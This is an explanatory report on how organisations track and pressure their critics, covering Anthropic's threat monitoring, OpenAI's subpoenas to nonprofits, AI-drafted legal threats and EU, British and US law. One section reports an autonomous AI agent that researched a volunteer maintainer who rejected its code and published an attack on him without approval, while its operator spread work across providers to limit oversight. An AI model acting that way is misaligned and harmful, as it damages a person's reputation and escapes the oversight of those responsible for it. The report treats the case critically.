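The decision to call the police is easy to defend because the threat was specific, with a weapon and a named target. The refusal to hand over the messages is harder to judge. It upholds the principle that a company should not give private conversations to the police on its own initiative, which matters to everyone who has told a chatbot something personal. But it left the officers with only the company's summary, which mentions everyone at Anthropic, while the message as reported mentions Amodei. Other messages may well have justified the wider wording, but the police had no way to check.

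Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, because an AI company that doesn't report a user faces serious liability if that user then kills somebody. He also expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people, including some they know the police should not be targeting.

The August 2026 job posting is the evidence closest to the tracking of critics. Anthropic was looking for an enterprise intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", including terrorism, crime, geopolitical instability and activism. The specialist would also collect open-source intelligence on specific "actors", which can mean people as well as groups.

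Security departments routinely use such lists, as Kroll's advertisement shows, and "activism" may mean only a blocked entrance. A job posting is also weaker evidence than completed work, because it describes what a company wants done. Even so, this one lists a lawful activity next to terrorism as something to investigate. An analyst who followed it literally could open a file on a person who had only organized a march.

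None of this reporting shows Anthropic using Claude to monitor activists. The article's subheading refers to the company "using its capabilities against dissenters", but the text describes only a contract with Samdesk, an in-house team and a planned hire. Claude appears only as the chatbot to which a man mentioned his rifle, and the accounts do not explain how the company learned of the message. Analysts at an AI company might well use its model to read and summarize material, but that is a guess.

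Boguslaw also says the monitoring contradicts Anthropic's position in its fight with the US Department of Defense, where it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The two positions can be consistent, because watching for threats to a few executives is much narrower than surveilling a whole population. The criticism would be stronger if Anthropic turned out to keep files on peaceful opponents, which its usage policy forbids customers to do with Claude.

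Much less is public about OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to search for leakers, but that search concerned its own employees, and its lockdown in November 2025 was a response to a particular threat. No comparable account describes how either company follows protesters or decides whom to track. This lack of accounts may not reflect how the companies behave. Anthropic's staff talked about their work in a vendor's promotional session, which a reporter could then quote. The companies are neighbors and face the same protesters, so it would be odd if only one of them watched for demonstrations.

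### How professionals assess a threat

Threat assessment as a profession owes a lot to a 1990s US Secret Service study of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to law enforcement beforehand. The researchers therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Many people who write "I will kill you" never take a step toward doing it.

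An assessor looks at whether a person has been researching the target's movements, acquiring a weapon, visiting the building or telling friends about a plan, and whether he has recently lost a job or a marriage. The assessor also looks for things that make violence less likely, such as a family he is close to or a willingness to talk. These findings shape a plan for managing the case, which may be as simple as a conversation or may involve doctors or police. The assessor repeats the assessment as circumstances change.

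This approach supports part of what Anthropic says it does. A team that waited for explicit threats would have missed most of the attackers in the Secret Service study, which is a good reason to follow worrying behavior over time. Grievances also belong in the assessment, because many attackers have one, and the suspect in the Altman case had written his down.

An assessor can infer very little from a grievance alone, since nearly everyone who shares it is harmless. Opposing data centers or organizing a march is not a step toward an attack. "Activism" in a job posting and "coordinated rhetoric" in a vendor's report are useful for predicting how many people will protest at a site, but investigating one of those people on either basis falls well short of professional practice.

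### Telling protection from tracking

Suppose Halvern, the invented refrigerator company, subscribes to a monitoring service that flags two people. The first is the man who posted that he will be waiting in the parking lot with a gun. The second is Cold Chain, whose newsletter has called the company's managers crooks for three months in a row. Although the service rates both as hostile, an outsider with access to Halvern's records could work out whether the company was protecting its staff or tracking a critic.

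Halvern could start by checking the reason for each file. For the man in the parking lot, an analyst can write down a weapon, a place and an intention, and attach the post. For Cold Chain, the analyst can write only that the newsletter keeps attacking the company. Halvern should require the post as well as the reason, because a reason alone can be invented, as when eBay's security chief told an analyst to make one up.

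The outsider could also count how many people on the list are not critics. Threat assessors typically deal with people like an admirer who keeps turning up at an executive's house, or an employee's violent former husband. If Halvern's list includes such people, Halvern is probably choosing people by how dangerous they seem. That would be hard to argue if the list were 40 people who had all complained about compressors.

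Time limits are harder to get right, because a team can only notice that someone is getting worse if it knows what that person did before. Halvern might close a file a year after the last worrying act, unless something new happens. The effect of that rule depends on what counts as new. If another angry article restarts the year, Cold Chain's file will stay open for as long as the newsletter exists. The file, if one was opened at all, will lapse if only conduct such as a threat or a visit counts. The Consulting Association's cards had no such limit, and some workers lost jobs over remarks from many years earlier.

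Access to the files matters for a similar reason. A receptionist needs a photograph of the man with the gun, but not his divorce records. Halvern's vendor may also hold copies and serve other companies in the same industry, which can turn a warning into a blacklist. If Halvern reports someone to the police, it can't delete the file they keep, even if it deletes its own.

The most revealing evidence would be a record of which departments had opened a file. Lawyers usually have a legitimate place in threat assessment, since US workplace standards recommend a team that includes security, human resources and legal staff. A Halvern lawyer might read the parking lot file to apply for a restraining order, but would be using protection as a pretext if they read Cold Chain's security file to prepare a defamation suit. Communications staff seldom need more than the time and place of a protest. If they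 are reading about a journalist's finances in a security file, or asked for the file in the first place, the company has moved from protecting its employees to targeting its critic.

The rifle case shows that at least one report to the police concerned a specific threat. But Anthropic has not said publicly how someone becomes a person of interest, how long their file stays open, or whether anyone outside security can read it. It could answer all three questions without telling a potential attacker anything useful.

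## How does a file on a critic become pressure on that person?

A file puts pressure on a critic only when somebody acts on it, and what they can do depends partly on what the file contains. Halvern, the invented refrigerator company, needs only a copy of the newsletter to answer it in public, but to complain to the people who pay the newsletter's writer, it has to know who they are. The table lists the usual responses, roughly from mildest to harshest.

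| Response | What the file supplies | What limits its use | What a language model makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply | The critic's claims and past mistakes | Anyone can read the reply and answer it | Drafting |
| Complaints to platforms | Accounts, and old posts that may break a rule | Labor, and the platform's own review | Searching years of posts, writing many complaints |
| Contact with an employer or funder | Who pays the critic | The recipient may show the letter to the critic or a reporter | Finding out who pays, tailoring the letter |
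| Legal letter or subpoena | A name, an address and statements to dispute | Lawyers' fees and bad publicity | Drafting, and sorting any documents that come back |
| Lawsuit | Evidence | Fees, a skeptical judge, anti-SLAPP laws in some places, and the critic's right to demand documents too | Legal research and drafting |
| Report to police | Posts that sound threatening | Officers may check, and a knowingly false report can be a crime | Picking out quotations, drafting |
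| Covert harassment | A home address, relatives, fears | Prison, and insiders who talk | Writing messages, running false accounts |

Escalation doesn't follow a strict order. A quiet call to a distributor could harm Cold Chain, the newsletter's writer, more than a lawsuit would, and eBay went almost straight from angry messages among executives to covert harassment.

A language model reduces the labor or skill needed in every row. It reduces legal risk much less, because a false accusation is just as defamatory when software drafts it. It can lower the risk of exposure by replacing staff who might become witnesses, but a hosted model can also raise that risk by giving its provider a record of the requests.

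Language models could change complaints to platforms the most, because labor was much of what limited them. Chinese operators claimed to have filed thousands against a single dissident, in a campaign with hundreds of staff. Models make less difference when a company contacts a critic's employer. The company seldom needs to send more than one letter, so faster drafting saves it perhaps an hour, and the model helps mainly by identifying the employer.

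### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Lawyers in a US civil lawsuit can send an outsider a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. A judge usually looks at it only if somebody objects. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas from the company in 2025. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defense against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. Nobody alleges that OpenAI used a language model to choose the recipients or write the demands.

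One recipient was Encode, a policy group with three employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was working on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinnertime to serve the papers.

The blogger thezvi reprinted all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned ties to Musk, and some of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Another concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The remaining three went well beyond Musk. OpenAI wanted the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates; every document about OpenAI's governance or structure; and every document and communication about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

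Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI, one for the group and one for himself. He told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he would not have minded being asked whether Musk funded the group, which had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. But OpenAI also asked for the names of all the group's funders and everything the group had on the company's restructuring. Johnston said a full answer would in practice have listed every journalist, congressional office, former OpenAI employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the subject. Some of those former employees had talked to him in confidence.

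A subpoena can put pressure on a critic and also add to the file on that critic. If the critic is a nonprofit, its subpoenaed emails would show who helped it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the subpoenas on X. He said Encode had quickly sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. OpenAI had the same question about other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed", that had also campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step in litigation, in which lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said the process server had phoned Calvin before the visit. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, complained in remarks quoted by The Decoder that the critics "duck, dodge,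 bob, and weave" about who pays them.

These reasons explain the questions about Musk, at least for Encode, which had joined the case by filing its brief. They explain the questions about SB 53 much less well, because a list of everyone Encode had talked to about the bill would have been useful to a company lobbying on it but of little obvious use against Musk. They are also weaker for the San Francisco Foundation, which says it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

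Broad opening demands are common, and OpenAI does not seem to have fought for these. Calvin's lawyers objected in writing and, he says, never got a reply. Kwon says that the lawyers on both sides were civil, that Encode denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that "Discovery is now closed". This could mean that OpenAI only ever wanted to know about Musk, or that most of the pressure came from receiving the demand.

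In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company began to reconsider, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was requesting. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that on August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer and held that questions about Meta's part in it must wait. No ruling on the nonprofits' own objections has come to light. Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury quickly and unanimously found he had sued too late, a question on which the nonprofits' funding had no bearing.

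### Legal threats drafted with AI

Most documented legal threats written with language models come from individuals and target companies. *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (Mohamed and Curran, 2026), written for a law firm's business clients, reports that people without lawyers now send more claims and settlement demands, and that these are more polished. They raise a company's defense costs even when they have no legal basis.

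Employment suits filed without a lawyer also rose 49% in a year, according to a count by a law firm that defends employers, cited by Strom (2026) in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Federal suits filed without a lawyer under the Fair Housing Act rose 69%. Neither figure separates out people who used chatbots, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. In Britain, lawyers quoted by the Law Gazette describe letters that apply American law or get the facts wrong, and some have started calling the weakest claims "legal spam".

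NPR's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. The insurer says a woman pursued it with frivolous legal actions after bad advice from ChatGPT, and it accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, among other things. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. Futurism reports that OpenAI also pointed to its terms of service, which forbid using ChatGPT's output for purposes that could have a legal effect on another person.

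An older case is closer to Cold Chain's situation, because the target was a small publisher. Dataconomy's *Fake AI lawyers start threatening people* (2024) describes a copyright notice that Ernie Smith, who runs the newsletter Tedium, received from a firm called Commonwealth Legal. The firm did not exist, and its "lawyers" were AI-generated. The sender wanted a link from Smith's site to improve another site's search ranking. Smith had not criticized anyone, but a company could try the same method to frighten a critic anonymously.

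There is no documented case of an organization using a language model to send legal threats to its critics. One reason may be that large companies can already afford a lawyer's letter, so a model is most useful to those who had no lawyer before. Policy analyst Samuel Hammond, commenting on the subpoenas, argued that OpenAI should show more restraint than other companies because it will soon have "fleets of long-horizon lawyer agents".

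### Sending a demand and answering it

Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that recipients would have to search their records extensively and write detailed responses, and that asking a court to cancel the subpoena would cost just as much. A $10,000 bill would have taken more than an eighth of the Midas Project's annual income.

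OpenAI's legal bill for the subpoenas is not public. If its lawyers charged $1,000 an hour, and spent 20 hours on the first subpoena and two hours adapting it for each of the other six nonprofits, the total would be $32,000, or about $4,600 per recipient. A language model that halved the hours would have saved OpenAI $16,000, a negligible amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

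Cheap drafting matters more to a smaller company with many critics. In the earlier example, Halvern's agent put names to 743 pseudonymous accounts. Suppose Halvern now wants to send a legal demand to every person named, including the 74 who were wrongly identified, and a lawyer charges $400 an hour. If the lawyer spends an hour on each letter, the letters cost about $297,000. If a model writes them and the lawyer spends five minutes checking each one, they cost about $25,000. The recipients still pay about $297,000 between them if each buys an hour of legal advice, so Halvern's spending falls from a dollar to about eight cents for every dollar they spend.

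Recipients of these letters can use chatbots too. For almost no money, Cold Chain could use a model to check whether the letter makes sense and draft a reply, much as people who sue their employers use one for help. But Cold Chain has more to lose than Halvern if its model misstates the law. Its writer may miss a court deadline or take down an accurate article, whereas Halvern would only have wasted a letter.

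### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its work, apparently without any person telling it to. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work for long periods with little supervision. It had proposed a small change to matplotlib's code from an account named MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions.

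The agent then researched Shambaugh and wrote a 1,100-word blog post about him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims that he disputes. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent also replied to the rejection with a link to the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described this as an AI trying to "bully its way into your software" by attacking his reputation.

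After Shambaugh turned down some code, the agent looked him up, assembled a case against him and published it. Turning down code hardly makes him a critic of an organization, but an organization might treat a critic the same way.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work, and usually answered its reports of new comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it was published, and that they reacted to the complaints by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent also had a file of instructions that it could edit itself, which included having strong opinions, not standing down, and not being an asshole.

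Shambaugh judges it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed it, and 5% likely that a human wrote the post. His best evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent it a message shortly before it published the attack. The operator's version of events can't be checked, and the published instructions could be invented.

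*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, found that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack, and that everything happened too fast for any human to intervene. The speed mattered only because the operator had set the agent up to publish posts about named people without approval. Requiring approval would have stopped the post, however fast the agent wrote it.

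The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. He was better prepared than most people would be. He recognized that the author was an AI agent, had already had his personal details removed from data brokers' files, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did, which gave each one less chance to notice the attack.

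No company is known to have used an agent against a critic in this way. At Halvern, it would take an employee telling an agent to deal with negative coverage and not to bother anyone with questions. The agent might then write to Cold Chain's distributors even though nobody at Halvern had decided that it should. eBay's security chief had to persuade his staff, but a manager with an agent would only have to set a vague goal and avoid reading the results.

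### Effects on what critics say

Subpoenas and published attacks did not silence the people in these cases. Calvin did not discuss the SB 53 request in detail until the governor had signed the bill, because he did not want to distract from it. He then told the whole story on X. He called that period the most stressful of his professional life. Johnston also kept criticizing OpenAI, but he thinks the subpoena might have silenced someone with less experience.

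The lasting damage to Johnston was financial. After the subpoena, he applied for insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". It would be one even if OpenAI never intended it, because a group that can't insure itself has to think harder about publishing its next report.

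The subpoenas also diverted attention. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were focusing on them, when the foundation wanted people to discuss who would control OpenAI's charitable assets. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticized the subpoenas publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". Other employees may have agreed with him but decided against taking that risk.

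Grimmelmann expected the demands to have a chilling effect, but the evidence for one is thin. The self-censorship Citizen Lab documented was a response to government threats, and the nonprofits' accounts come from recipients who chose to speak. A group that quietly dropped a campaign after getting a subpoena would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

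## What do existing laws forbid?

No general law in the European Union, Britain or the United States forbids an organization from keeping files on its critics. The EU and Britain regulate the file itself, even if it names only one person. American law does not restrict most files until someone uses them to harm a person, screen a job applicant or interfere with employees who are organizing. Nearly all of these rules predate language models, and they apply to a model's output much as they would to a card index.

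### Collecting information about critics

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including what that person has published. Whether someone is identifiable depends partly on how much time and money it would take to identify them, so agents that can name an account's owner for a few dollars bring more pseudonymous accounts under the law. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. Halvern, the fictional refrigerator company, therefore could not avoid the law by using a server in Ohio to store its data about a technician in Lyon.

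A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Few critics would consent to a company keeping a file on them, so it would normally rely on its "legitimate interests". To do so, it must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that aim. Reading Cold Chain's newsletter to learn why compressors fail would easily meet this test, and so would keeping a file on the man who posted that he would be waiting in the parking lot with a gun. Identifying the writer behind Cold Chain is harder to justify, because Halvern can answer an article without knowing who wrote it, though it would need a name to sue over a false article. Halvern doesn't need to record the writer's joke about a late mortgage payment.

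The GDPR gives stronger protection to some data, including data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, union membership or health. A company may not use such data unless a specific exception applies. The exception most likely to apply here covers facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stronger protection extends to data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A technician who posts about canvassing for a party has made his politics public. If he posts only about fishing and church suppers, and Halvern uses a model to guess his party from those posts, Halvern has created sensitive data and probably has no exception to cover it. Opposition to a new data center could well count as a political opinion, though complaints about refrigerators do not.

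Failure to notify people may be the easiest violation to prove. A company that gets personal data from anyone other than the person concerned must tell that person within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on. The notice must say who holds the data, why, where it came from and what rights the person has. The law excuses a company if notifying people would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the file. A company whose agent has written 500 profiles would struggle to claim disproportionate effort, because the agent could also write the notices. A security team following the man with the gun has a good case that a notice would defeat the purpose, but a communications department doesn't have that case just because it would prefer its critics not to know.

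Anyone can also ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, and the company normally has a month to answer. It must say who has received the data, by name if the person asks. If the company's legal basis for keeping a file is "legitimate interests", the person can object. The company must then stop using the file unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A company planning to sue a critic could use the legal claim exception.

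Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but Parliament loosened some of them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. A company that needs personal data to prevent or detect crime no longer has to weigh its own interests against those of the person the data describes. Someone who asks for their file is entitled only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds. The crime provision makes real threat assessment simpler, but it also gives a company a reason to label a critic's file as crime prevention.

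British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly restore names that an organization has removed from personal data, unless the organization consents or a defense such as the public interest applies. The rule would fit someone who identified people in redacted interviews like those Anthropic released. It fits Cold Chain poorly, because the writer chose the pseudonym and no organization had removed the writer's name.

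In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that the country's data protection law covers Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the web, because its foreign clients use the photographs to monitor people's behavior. The same reasoning could apply to an American vendor that sells profiles of British critics.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the First Amendment would limit one. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of what individual doctors prescribed or using them for marketing. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. A law against compiling public facts about people would meet the same objection. It would also hamper Halvern and a reporter investigating it equally.

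*Nader v. General Motors* (1970) is one of the best-known American rulings on a company that investigated a critic. Ralph Nader, who wrote a book on unsafe cars, accused the company of questioning his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, following him, tapping his phone and sending women to proposition him. New York's highest court, applying the law of Washington, D.C., held that wiretapping was an invasion of privacy and that following him could be one if it went far enough, but that questioning his acquaintances was not. By that standard, an agent that only reads public posts would almost certainly be acting lawfully.

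American courts protect anonymous critics when a company goes to court to identify them. The company usually has to sue the unknown user and subpoena the platform for the name. Many state courts follow or adapt *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision that requires the company to first try to notify the user, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for its claim. But Halvern doesn't need a judge's permission to have an agent infer Cold Chain's name from a trade show in Columbus and a complaint about a former boss.

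About 20 states have passed broad privacy laws, and those of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect in January 2026. The state laws typically exempt public information, and most exempt data about employees. California's law covers employees of companies above a certain size. The state's attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that people can ask for the inferences a company has drawn about them, even from public sources. A technician in Fresno may therefore have no right to Halvern's copies of his public posts but could ask for his hostility score.

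The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies, but not companies, from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement.

### The French decision on Monsanto

In July 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Monsanto €400,000 under the GDPR over a scored list that a public relations firm had compiled for Monsanto's glyphosate campaign. Enforcement Tracker's *Monsanto Company* cites two articles of the GDPR. One requires companies to inform people whose data they got from other sources, and the other concerns a company's contract with a firm that handles data for it.

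The CNIL did not hold such lists unlawful in themselves or require people's consent. But according to the news site IBTimes, it said a list should include only people who could "reasonably expect" to be on one because of their line of business or public standing. A politician who votes on pesticides can expect lobbyists to keep notes, unlike a repair technician who once wrote to Cold Chain's letters page. Under that test, Halvern would have to remove many of its critics even if it had told all of them about the list.

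CNIL fined Monsanto even though much of the information was public and the company had hired an outside firm. Adam points out in *CNIL fines Monsanto Company, July 26th 2021* that many GDPR duties apply to data anyone could easily find, and to data from before the law took effect if a company still keeps it. According to BDK Advokati, the decision clarified how to tell the company responsible for data from a firm that only processes it, and CNIL interpreted the duty to inform strictly. Halvern would be in much the same position as Monsanto if it hired a vendor or had a hosted model write the profiles.

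The decision imposed no separate penalty for the scores, so it does not settle how far a company may go in ranking people once it has told them about the list.

Monsanto's fine came to roughly €2,000 for each person in the file. This was low, given that the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although Enforcement Tracker ranks it 268th among the 3,050 fines it lists. Seven people complained, after the press had exposed the file. If it had stayed secret, they would not have known to complain, which is the main weakness of a duty to inform.

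### Scoring people

The Court of Justice has dealt with political scores more directly. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess which parties people might favor from social and demographic data. One man was upset at the party it had assigned him. In 2023 the court ruled that people can claim compensation for even minor distress caused by a breach of the GDPR, but must prove that they suffered it. A critic who found a false entry about money troubles could make a similar claim. Each award would probably be small, but 500 of them would add up to a large sum.

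The GDPR forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, apart from a few exceptions. In 2023 the court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it to grant or refuse a loan. In February 2025 the court added that the person affected can demand an explanation of how the procedure used their data. If Halvern canceled technicians' service contracts based on a model's hostility scores, it would have to explain a score of 8 out of 10 to a technician who asked. That could be difficult, because the reason a model gives for a score may not be what produced it.

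Britain relaxed its version of this rule in February 2026. Companies may now make most automated decisions if they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as political opinions.

The EU's AI Act goes further and has banned social scoring outright since February 2025. The law firm Freshfields sets out the elements of the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers companies as well as governments and applies only when all the elements are met, so it would cover Halvern's list only if the list met every one.

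The ban applies only when an AI system evaluates or classifies people. A language model that scores Halvern's files meets this condition, but the ban would not have covered Monsanto's list if the agency's staff had scored it by hand.

The evaluation must also extend over a period of time. A score that the model updates with each issue of the newsletter probably qualifies, but a single ranking based on one week's posts might not.

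The prohibition applies only if the system evaluates people based on their social behavior or on their known or inferred personal or personality characteristics. Publishing a newsletter is social behavior, and hostility is a characteristic the model inferred, so Halvern would have little basis for arguing that its system doesn't meet this condition.

The score must also lead to worse treatment. If Halvern uses it only to decide which article to answer first, Cold Chain is hardly worse off. A complaint to the distributors who give the writer work would clearly meet this requirement if the score contributed to the decision to send it.

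The last element is met if the bad treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behavior. Halvern could argue that the contexts are related because the newsletter, the distributors and the compressors all belong to the refrigeration trade, but that argument weakens if the score also reflects a joke about a mortgage. Even within the trade, costing a writer their income over an accurate article looks disproportionate, though barring the man with the gun from the premises looks proportionate.

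The ban therefore probably covers a scored list of critics if Halvern uses it to punish them, but not if Halvern only keeps the list. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission wants the AI Act's bans read broadly, which would help a critic in a doubtful case. No published decision appears to address whether this ban covers a company's list of critics. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Paul, Weiss adds that people can ask a national court for an injunction, although the act gives them no express right to damages.

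Calling the number a threat score would not necessarily help Halvern. The AI Act also bans systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, though that ban mainly targets policing.

### Lists of workers

Britain banned anti-union blacklists after the regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept the construction industry's blacklist. *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists meant to help employers or employment agencies discriminate against them. Employment Cases Update's *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) explains that workers can go to an employment tribunal if such a list deprives them of a job or an agency's services, or leads to other bad treatment.

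The definition has two large gaps. It does not protect a worker who complained about safety without any link to a union. It also depends on why somebody compiled the list. Halvern could argue that a model had sorted employees' posts to measure morale, and that a manager only later noticed who the organizers were. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 would still forbid Halvern to dismiss or punish the organizers for union activity, but the list itself might be lawful.

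Since February 18, 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 has let ministers ban discriminatory use of a list of union members, whatever its original purpose, and ban its sale or supply for that use. Ministers still have to write the rules, which are expected in 2027 and will cover lists created by predictive technology, according to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives the example of a list that AI compiles for another purpose, which would become prohibited once somebody sold, supplied or used it to discriminate. The power covers only union members and people who take part in union activities.

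In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer may not spy on that activity or create the impression that it is spying. It may watch a rally at its own gate, but having a model search employees' posts for organizers would probably break the law. The Act does not protect supervisors, independent contractors, or most employees who complain only on their own behalf.

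The National Labor Relations Act has not changed, but enforcement weakened in 2025. In February the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, withdrew a 2022 memo that had argued for tighter limits on electronic monitoring. The board also had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025.

America's Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to firms that regularly compile information on people's character, reputation or way of life and supply it to others for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before buying such a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The Consulting Association would very likely have come under this law had it operated in America.

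The act would not cover Halvern's own research on an applicant, because it regulates reports from outside suppliers. An employer that once paid for a background report can now have an AI agent write one in-house for less, and federal law gives the applicant no right to see it. Outside suppliers also face less pressure than before. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said the act can cover dossiers and algorithmic scores about workers, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. Courts can still interpret the act that way.

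### Acting on the file

Prosecutors charged eBay under the federal stalking statute for its harassment of the Steiners. The statute requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts, that uses the mail, the internet or travel across state lines. The offender must intend to harm, harass or intimidate the victim, or watch the victim for one of those purposes. The conduct must also cause fear of serious injury, or cause or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. A secret file on its own normally wouldn't cause that fear or distress, though it could help prove intent.

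Intent would be hard to prove if an agent did the harassing, because a prosecutor would need evidence that some person wanted the victim harassed. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post denied ordering it.

Britain's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 is easier to apply to such a case. It covers people who knew, or ought to have known, that their conduct amounted to harassment. The victim can sue as well as go to the police, and courts can hold an employer liable for what its staff do at work. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company had sent a former customer months of threatening letters about money she did not owe, and argued that a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal let her claim go ahead and observed that people program the computer and enter the data. Halvern could expect a similar answer if it blamed its agent.

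EU countries have their own harassment laws, and a 2024 directive requires them to make serious cyberstalking a crime by June 2027.

Lawsuits are harder to restrict, since a company is entitled to sue over a false and damaging article. A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is brought more to burden a critic than to win. The European Union's Anti-SLAPP Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024), lets the target ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant must then substantiate it. The court can require the claimant to provide security for the target's costs. If it finds the case abusive, it can order the claimant to pay those costs in full and impose a penalty. Member states must also refuse to enforce judgments from abusive suits brought outside the EU.

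Threats or harassment before the suit count as signs of abuse under the directive, so a file that showed Halvern planning both could help Cold Chain in court. The newsletter's subject would probably qualify for protection too. The directive counts product quality and safety as matters of public interest when they affect health, the environment or consumer rights, and a refrigerator that lets a restaurant's food spoil can affect health.

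But these safeguards apply only once somebody goes to court. If Halvern's model drafts 700 legal threats and the company never sues, the recipients have no lawsuit to ask a judge to dismiss.

The directive also covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. A case counts as cross-border unless both parties are based in the court's country and every other relevant element is there too. *Italy's anti-SLAPP law* (Giufrè, 2026) cites a finding by a coalition of campaign groups that only 8.5% of European SLAPPs are cross-border. A country that adopts only the directive's minimum requirements may therefore leave more than 90% of targets without the new protection.

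The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive binds 26 member states, all except Denmark, and they had until May 7, 2026 to put it into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final acts in only seven: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Hungary had apparently not started. The Netherlands planned a single amendment to its code of civil procedure, on security for costs.

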